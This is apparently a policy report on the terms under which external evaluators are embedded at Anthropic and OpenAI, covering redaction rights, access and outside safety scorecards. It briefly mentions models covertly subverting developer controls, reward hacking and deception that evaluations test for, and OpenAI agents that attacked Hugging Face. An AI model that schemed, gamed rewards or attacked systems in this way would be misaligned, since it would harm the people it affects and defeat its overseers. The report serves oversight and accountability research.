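The November terms protect METR's freedom to state its conclusions better than its freedom to explain them. Whether that is enough depends on how far outsiders should rely on an evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that outsiders should not have to rely on it. The science of how AI systems might escape human control is young, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. In Cotra's view, researchers cannot develop good safety standards from opaque judgments, so the evidence about risk should be public.

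This argument applies especially to the November report. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied. METR had no such rules for deciding what a mixture of interviews, benchmark scores and internal forecasts implied about the pace of research. Another team might have read the same material differently, as METR's own remark about multiple interpretations suggests, but other researchers cannot check this without the evidence.

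Anthropic says that evaluators can see what the public cannot and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In November the public received most of the conclusions but much less of the evidence. The company could reply that an investigation with nothing sensitive to redact would have been shallower. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for a deeper investigation, and considers the report worth having.

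Mowshowitz also proposes that Congress could obtain the full report and could subpoena Anthropic for the rest of what it knows, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence without giving it to other AI developers. They would need experts to help them interpret it, and the review would be a second opinion only if those experts came from outside both METR and Anthropic.

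## The published terms for evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring external evaluators inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can see material that outsiders testing a nearly finished model rarely see, such as training records and the logs of internal monitoring systems. This gives the developer more secrets to protect, so the publication terms matter more than they did for ordinary tests. Some of the evaluators have described those terms in unusual detail. Transluce, for example, has disclosed what OpenAI will let it see, who can remove material from its report, and which results it may not publish at all.

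### From pledges to agreements

The pledges came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September with a similar promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access" to internal company systems, and critics later judged what OpenAI delivered against it. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

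Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider cannot find out by querying a model whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

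Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin reported.

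Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the relevant commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, it is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who works entirely off-site.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also using SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI made a similar announcement on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

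### What the public has been told

The table compares the main published descriptions of these arrangements. A dash means the item is missing from the passages compared, though it may appear elsewhere.

| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Access | Duration | Payment | What the developer may remove | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risk assessments | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | — | — | Material in preset categories, as judged by Anthropic | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
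| Anthropic, Accenture | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | — | Anthropic pays | — | — |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months | — | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research, in two reports |
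| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | — | — | — | Goodfire, as the work progresses |
| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, with chain of thought; selected evaluations and transcripts | Six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Transluce |

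These are summaries, which can leave out awkward clauses. Transluce introduces its list with "The terms of this agreement include", so there may be others. Its announcement doesn't reproduce the contract, and readers therefore can't check the wording of the redaction clause or find out what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 predate all of these agreements and may not reflect their terms.

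Even so, this is a considerable change from those excerpts, which made an agreement's terms confidential and required OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator published anything. Transluce has now described its terms before starting work, and says it has editorial control over its report. OpenAI either changed the contract or gave permission. Either way, the public learned the terms before it could know whether the findings would make the company look good.

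### Anthropic: no veto, but a right to redact

Six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices, using equipment and workspace that the company supplies. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from the company.

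Anthropic has no veto over an entire report, but it can require METR to remove material that falls within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them. How much METR can publish depends on how broad the categories are. A category such as "details of training compute" would leave METR free to publish most of what it learned, while "information about research progress" could cover nearly everything in a report on the pace of research. Anthropic also has an incentive to interpret the categories broadly, because the secrets they protect are its own.

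METR's recent publications on Anthropic came out under different terms. Anthropic still had a veto over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, five days after the announcement. The reviewers' engagement predated the announcement, and they expected different terms in future. For the November assessment of AI research at the company, METR says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which sounds broader than a set of predefined categories. The older terms may still have applied to work that began in August, or the categories may together cover almost everything non-public. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the list of categories.

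Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison supports giving evaluators access, but it is a poor guide to what they should be able to publish. US bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, so an examination can have consequences even though the report is usually confidential. METR has no such power over Anthropic. If the company disagrees with a warning, METR's main recourse is to tell the public, so redactions limit an embedded evaluator's influence more than confidentiality limits a bank examiner's.

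The published terms for Accenture are much less detailed. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. That figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture as fees. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but would prefer pooled or government funding.

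Under Anthropic's October criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could earn large fees from Anthropic without depending on them, so the payment alone doesn't break this rule. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so readers of its findings would want to know how much other work it does for Anthropic or with Anthropic's products. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 what governments could do to help, including with money.

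### OpenAI: four assessments with different purposes

OpenAI's announcement describes all four organisations as embedded assessors, but their work differs enough that the shared label can mislead.

Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the team size as six and describes its access rules as "scoped". Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued that evaluators needed employee-equivalent access, so the pilot is a partial success by Apollo's own standard.

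METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and it can also reward cheating that the grader fails to detect. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed run and resources. But OpenAI chose the limits of the assessment, so finding no misaligned behaviour in this run would be little evidence about others. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

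Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right because the main product is advice to the developer. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should know about both the approach and Anthropic's investment in the firm.

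Unlike METR and Apollo, Transluce will mainly assess OpenAI's internal evaluations, checking whether they reliably detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. Poor evaluations would weaken OpenAI's claims about several models.

### Reporting what the developer refused

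Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A promise like this would improve almost any access statement.

Access statements usually list only what the evaluator received. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR listed four things that OpenAI had provided but didn't say whether it had asked for anything else. Suppose Transluce reads 10,000 transcripts from one training run and finds that OpenAI's tests caught every serious case of deception. Suppose OpenAI also refused its request for transcripts from a second run. Readers would then have good reason to trust the result less, but they couldn't learn of the refusal from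 a list of what Transluce received.

Transluce's promise to report refused requests for access doesn't cover staff whom OpenAI rejects. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, since a person with access to unreleased models could do a lot of damage. But if OpenAI rejected the team's most experienced investigator, the published terms wouldn't require anyone to disclose it.

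### Results on internal models

The most serious restriction in Transluce's terms prevents it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model.

The reason is probably that test results for an unreleased model would show competitors what OpenAI can do and perhaps what it plans to launch. For a forthcoming product, that would justify a delay until launch day. The published terms don't mention a delay or specify whether Transluce could publish its results if OpenAI released the model later. A similar restriction in the 2025 contract excerpts ended when the model was released, so it would never have ended for a model that OpenAI kept for itself.

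This matters because the incident behind the September pledges involved experimental models. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's evaluations work well on the released models but miss half the deception in an internal one. The public report could describe only the result for the released models. It could include a general warning that the agreement excluded internal models, but readers would not learn of a specific reason to worry about them.

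Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard against managers who might want to bury a bad result, provided that the committee acts on it. As with the EU Code's Model Report, one reader gets the full account and the public gets a reduced one, but here that reader is part of OpenAI's own governing structure rather than a regulator.

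Apollo Research may be able to say more about internal use. The disclosure terms it posted do not mention a ban like Transluce's. Its second report will cover evaluations, internal deployment and detectability.

### What employees tell an evaluator

Conversations with staff can reveal problems that no document records. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

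For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks during a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, publish the finding subject to OpenAI's requests for redaction. If the records were missing or outside the agreed access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

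A good argument for this rule is that employees can be wrong, and a casual remark shouldn't become a published fact about a company without some check. But OpenAI could refuse to attest to a claim because it is false, true but secret, or true and embarrassing, and readers who learn only that it declined can't tell which. Requiring OpenAI to choose between "inaccurate" and "accurate but confidential" would help, and would reveal very little about the underlying secret.

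Apollo also faces limits on whom it can talk to. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches its assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. This may well deter someone who wants to report a problem their manager has ignored. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

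### How the terms compare with outside proposals

On 18 September, the same day as Anthropic's Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask companies to limit the scope of NDAs and to let evaluators tell the public how they worked, what they found, what access they had and what other terms they accepted. They say redaction should be limited in time and allowed only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

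Transluce's pilot does well on the first part, since the public knows its length, purpose, funding and main restrictions, and Transluce has promised to document its conditions under the Forum's AEF-1 standard in the final report. The agreement is looser than the letter on redaction. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information", and "other non-public information" could include a fact that is merely embarrassing. Apollo's terms are better here, because OpenAI may not request a redaction just for an unfavourable finding. A company could usually find another reason to remove an unfavourable detail, but it would have to state that reason.

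Neither evaluator's published terms make clear who has the final say. OpenAI can "request" redactions, which might mean that the evaluator can refuse. Transluce's disagreements with OpenAI go first to its contact there, then to executives and the board's safety committee, though Transluce can also approach the committee directly. All of these people belong to OpenAI or the foundation behind it. The committee is meant to be independent of management, so this is better than leaving the decision to the communications team, but the committee isn't a neutral arbiter.

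Transluce also doesn't state how long OpenAI can spend on the report, which the company will receive before release. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include a section on "responsible disclosure periods", and in its September principles the company asked for time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can protect users while a company repairs a flaw. For evaluators who test models after release, the EU Code normally caps the delay at 30 business days, and an embedded evaluator's agreement could set a similar limit.

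Three of the letter's signatories lead or work for Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, though all signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fell short of the letter's minimum. The evaluators probably had only enough bargaining power to persuade OpenAI to let them describe the restrictions, not drop them.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes a related proposal in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Embedded assessors would report at least quarterly, and an exit clause would ensure that the public still learned an engagement's purpose and dates. That disclosure would address most of the harm from silent exits, since readers could count the assessments that produced no report.

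OpenAI's pilots already achieve part of this, because the evaluators announced them in advance. If Transluce's report never appears, people will know that six weeks of alignment evaluations produced nothing public, and journalists can ask why. An exit clause would matter more for later engagements that nobody announces. A quarterly minimum would add little to a six-week pilot but would help with METR's work at Anthropic. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but a fixed schedule would let outsiders notice if one were missing.

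Apollo Research insists on the right to publish the limits of its own work. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. Under its agreement with OpenAI, each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Explaining the effect on readers is more valuable, because an evaluator that has seen the evidence may remain confident in a conclusion after a redaction, while readers have no evidence to check.

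### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers all four organisations good choices, but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. This looks to him like a retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one, though he hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards fuller access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

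The strongest evidence for this view is Transluce's statement that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce had just negotiated the agreement, so it had little reason to understate the access it had obtained. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that an employee without it would miss much of what was going on.

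OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to key safety claims. Transluce's announcement partly supports Raila's expectation, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

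A pilot is a sensible way to find security problems before widening access, and Anthropic also acknowledged the lack of standards. But that lack doesn't explain why the terms offer less than Altman pledged. There were no standards when he promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. The company could say that the pilots fall short of the pledge and give a date for meeting it.

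The public can debate this only because the evaluators described the limits they worked under. If OpenAI had announced four "embedded assessors" under contracts that required secrecy about the terms, most readers would have assumed that Altman had kept his word.

Even with full employee access, an evaluator could reach unreliable conclusions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, argued at a conference on 15 October that reviewers also need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may misjudge the agent that a company uses. Embedded evaluators therefore have to describe their methods as carefully as their access. Redactions can still leave readers unable to check the reasoning, as in METR's November report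 on Anthropic.

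## Outside scorecards that grade developers on external testing

Few readers have time to compare every developer's system cards and agreements with evaluators, so scorecards can save them some work. But a good mark for external testing can mean that a company let outsiders test its models, told the public about the test, or promised tests in a policy document.

Three of the four best-known scorecards are still maintained. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year and released the fourth edition in July 2026. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, also updated its ratings that month, according to FLI. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published the latest edition of their annual index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in December 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025) last updated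 the fourth scorecard, his website AI Lab Watch, on 15 September 2025 and announced that month that he was no longer maintaining it.

### What the AI Safety Index looks for

FLI compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", covers whether outsiders can test a model before release and "the degree to which those evaluators operate independently from the model developer". FLI divides independence into institutional affiliation, control over methods, control over access, and freedom to publish. It collects evidence on most of the access terms, including who the evaluators are, the depth and length of their access, their pay, and their right to publish.

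FLI's staff took this evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. They gave it to a panel of seven experts, who gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed. External testing is one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain, so it has no separate grade. In that domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. FLI names OpenAI as the leader in the domain, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade.

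The panel was supposed to judge external testing by how comprehensive the evaluations were, how deep the access was and how much autonomy the evaluators had. These criteria favor good access terms, while naming an evaluator or publishing the terms helps a company mainly because reviewers can only give credit for what they can see. The domain's grading scale runs from "independent review" for an A to "no external review" for a D, and disclosure of the terms isn't part of any level.

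This gives companies with poor terms little reason to publish them. Suppose one developer discloses that its evaluators had three days and needed approval to publish, while another writes only that leading experts tested its model. A reviewer can find two specific faults in the first developer's terms but none in the second's. FLI's report partly guards against this by criticising some companies for limited disclosure. But it also criticises OpenAI and Google DeepMind for offering to pay evaluators, which both companies had disclosed.

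A related indicator, "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", covers whether outsiders check a developer's own tests and whether their findings are published unredacted. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned". METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report came out months after the cut-off, so Anthropic's entry could change in the next edition.

### What the companies told FLI

The survey answers are more useful than the grades for learning about access terms. Five companies responded. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the table shows what the other four disclosed. A dash means the company gave no answer on that point in the survey.

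| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators named | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, UK AISI, CAISI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | UK AISI |
| Deepest access | Model without safety training or filters; visible chain of thought | Model without safety filters | Model without safety training or filters | — |
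| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | — | — |
| Query limits | Above customers' limits, but capped | Above customers' limits where needed, but capped | Above customers' limits, but capped | — |
| Publication terms | Work from before release needs approval; OpenAI decides what goes in its system card | Google publishes its own summary and has the final say | — | Evaluators may publish after review and possible redaction |
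| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No | — | Yes | — |

Some of these answers fill gaps in the companies' other documents. OpenAI's playbook described two outside tests of GPT-5.5 without saying how long either evaluator had. OpenAI also told FLI that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it explains why one of the reports is missing from METR's list.

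FLI asks each company for the "highest level" of access and the "longest period" that any evaluator received, so the answers describe only the company's most generous arrangements. A company that gave one firm 17 days with a model and four others three days each could truthfully choose "more than two weeks". The firm with the most time might also not be the one with the deepest access, but a reader could easily assume that one firm had both. FLI could fix this by asking companies to list the access and time they gave each evaluator.

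OpenAI's answers to the question on independence differ by evaluator. OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it, but listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. The missing financial information doesn't prove that any of those three depends on OpenAI's money, but it shows readers whose finances to ask about. They couldn't learn that from a system card that only described the testers as "independent".

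FLI cannot verify what companies tell it, and its summary doesn't always match its own evidence. The report calls OpenAI the only company to disclose whether outside testing came before or after internal deployment. But the appendix includes a better answer from Meta, which said the outside tests were complete before broad internal use.

### How much one indicator can change a grade

FLI averages the six domain scores to get a company's overall score, so each domain counts for a sixth. The panel decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. If a reviewer weighted the six Risk Assessment indicators equally, external testing would make up 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 of the overall score, or about 2.8%.

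Publication terms would count for much less. Autonomy is one of the three criteria for judging external testing, and freedom to publish is one of the four parts of autonomy. If these levels were also weighted equally, freedom to publish would have a share of 1/36 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/432, or about 0.2%.

On FLI's scale an F is worth 0 points and an A is worth 4. A company that rose from an F to an A on external testing as a whole would add 4/36, or about 0.11 points, to its overall score. The same rise on freedom to publish alone would add 4/432, or less than 0.01. By comparison, Anthropic (2.66) is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI (2.28). OpenAI is only 0.02 points below the value of a C+, but even a rise from an F to an A on freedom to publish would not close that gap. FLI's report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

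A reviewer who cared about publication terms could give them more weight, but readers wouldn't know, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish a mark for each indicator.

### Promises and disclosures

SaferAI grades companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each worth about 1.5% of the total on average. SaferAI's ratings in summer 2025 used a scale from 0%, for a practice the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, for an exemplary one (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

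Anthropic had the highest overall score in the paper, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Independent checks were among the weakest areas. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A developer could therefore earn credit for promising outside testing and then give the evaluator two days with the model, while one that gave evaluators a month could earn nothing for it because its framework didn't mention them. Readers would learn little about the access terms of a particular test even from a perfect mark on such a criterion.

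A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so the promises in that framework still matter. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most important decisions. A company could offer outside testers almost any access terms and still comply with such wording.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead grades disclosure by the companies behind foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. For the 2024 edition, researchers scored each company on whether its disclosures satisfied each of 100 indicators. A scheme like this can reward a company for publishing unflattering facts. If an indicator required companies to disclose how much time each evaluator had, "three days" would earn the same credit as "three months". That is the right rule for encouraging companies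 to publish access terms, although readers would still have to judge the answer.

External testing is a small part of the index, which also covers subjects such as training data and basic facts about the model. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the 2025 edition lists third-party involvement as a weak point. The companies in the index changed, so the fall is not a clean measure of declining openness. Only six companies appear in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

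AI Lab Watch scored companies on what they did to reduce extreme risks. Its "Risk info sharing" category covered how they told others about incidents, risks and capabilities. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 35% in that category, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13%, and Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0%. The category is broader than external testing, and the scores are now too old to use for judging current models.

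### Why OpenAI can be both first and last

OpenAI's marks show how much depends on what a scorecard measures.

| Scorecard and date | What it graded | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, July 2026 | Risk assessment, including external testing | C+; named as the leader of nine companies |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Commitments in its safety framework | 33%; second, behind Anthropic on 35% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Sharing information about risks | 32%; second of seven |
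| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Public disclosure about the company's models | Last of the six companies scored every year |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) rates OpenAI well because the company uses many outside testers and gives some of them a version of the model without safety training. A year earlier, FLI's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also credited OpenAI with sharing more details about external evaluations.

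Much of the Stanford-led index has nothing to do with evaluators. Stanford CRFM reports that OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI all scored zero for basic information about their models. Among the six long-standing companies, OpenAI ranked second in 2023, and Anthropic has since risen from fifth to second.

The two results are compatible, because a company can work with seven outside evaluators and still refuse to publish ordinary facts about the model they tested. OpenAI's survey answers are more useful than any of the four marks for judging how far to trust a clean result from an outside test of GPT-5.5.

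SaferAI's ratings and FLI's grades also share some inputs. FLI's own panel assigns the grades, but the Safety Frameworks domain uses indicators that SaferAI developed and evidence that SaferAI supplied. Anthropic comes first in both, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

### Objections to the scores

OpenAI objected to some of FLI's questions while answering them. When FLI asked which forms of retaliation OpenAI's whistleblowing policy prohibits, OpenAI declined to choose from the list. It replied that dismissal, demotion and the rest count as retaliation under established law "notwithstanding the way this question is worded", so a general ban covers them. The objection is reasonable, since a policy can protect people without listing every form of retaliation, though FLI could answer that employees read the policy and not the case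 law.

OpenAI also denied that free model credits give evaluators a financial incentive, arguing that evaluators use them mainly for testing. That seems right for credits that an evaluator can spend only on the assessment, but the argument is weaker for direct payment, which OpenAI also offers.

Companies could fairly object that some indicators measure agreement with a policy position. FLI's Information Sharing domain includes whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer might publish all the access terms for every test and still oppose that call. The domain also records whether a company completed FLI's survey. Rewarding participation makes more sense because the answers became public, but it means that a company's grade depends partly on its cooperation with the grader.

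Scorecards also draw criticism for giving precise numbers. After Stein-Perlman introduced his in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader, Anders Lindström, praised the breakdown but called it silly to give a percentage based on guesswork, and asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman had already conceded that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but he considered the numbers much better than nothing.

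His defence is strongest where readers can check the evidence behind a score. Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company that disagrees can point to the passage the graders misread. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it harder to argue that the standard is impossible.

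FLI concedes that its graders find it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. For example, the Grok 4.1 card, on which FLI assessed xAI, doesn't specify any outside testing, and xAI did not answer the survey, so the graders could not tell from either whether outsiders had tested the model for a month or not at all.

Graders can also have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. The index discloses this on its first page. It says that the team had finalised all scores beforehand, that he then left the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

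### Whether scoring makes companies disclose more

FLI's survey is the best evidence that it does. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for FLI that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and given the public "critical new information". This is FLI's assessment of its own work, but the published answers support it. The July 2026 report lists durations, publication terms and financial relationships that are hard to find elsewhere.

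It is less clear that the grades themselves had any effect. A company might answer because a well-known organisation asked, whatever mark it expected. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. Researchers for the Stanford-led index also asked developers for information in 2024, and 14 of the 19 they contacted sent reports on the indicators. The average score fell the following year, which suggests that any gains in openness may not last.

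Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Their own study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, which a scorecard can reveal but not prevent.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made its questions more precise. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), FLI's evidence sheet for an earlier edition of its scorecard, already listed evaluators and publication terms. The 2026 survey added questions about each evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency. OpenAI responded to the change with separate lists of evaluators, which suggests that a well-designed question can lead developers to disclose more information, as well as inform a grade.

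### How companies responded to what evaluators found

Scorecards mostly grade whether outside testing happened and how well it was done. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examined what companies did with the results. Stephen Casper and three co-authors at the centre collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

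Casper and his co-authors classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

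They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The study documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure (154 of 179 findings) counts problems with no documented response, so it would include any flaw a developer fixed quietly and any safeguard it announced without crediting the evaluator. Based on the public record, companies could have responded to anywhere from 14% to 100% of the findings. The Belfer Center accordingly concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

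The sample also contains only published findings, so it omits any that a developer blocked under a contract or that an evaluator kept private at a government's request. OpenAI told FLI that some government testers prefer not to publish their full findings. The true response rate could be higher or lower than the sample's. Companies may fix problems more readily when evaluators report them in private before launch, but they may also have the most reason to suppress findings they don't intend to act on.

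Knowing what access an evaluator had would help readers interpret a developer's lack of response to the findings. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model helped with a cyberattack, and the developer never publicly responds. If the evaluator tested an early checkpoint without safeguards, the developer may have had nothing to fix in the released product. The lack of response is much more worrying if the evaluator tested the released product itself.

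*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts evaluations instead of responses, but by its own account it too covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 by outsiders. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and developers help to fund some of them.

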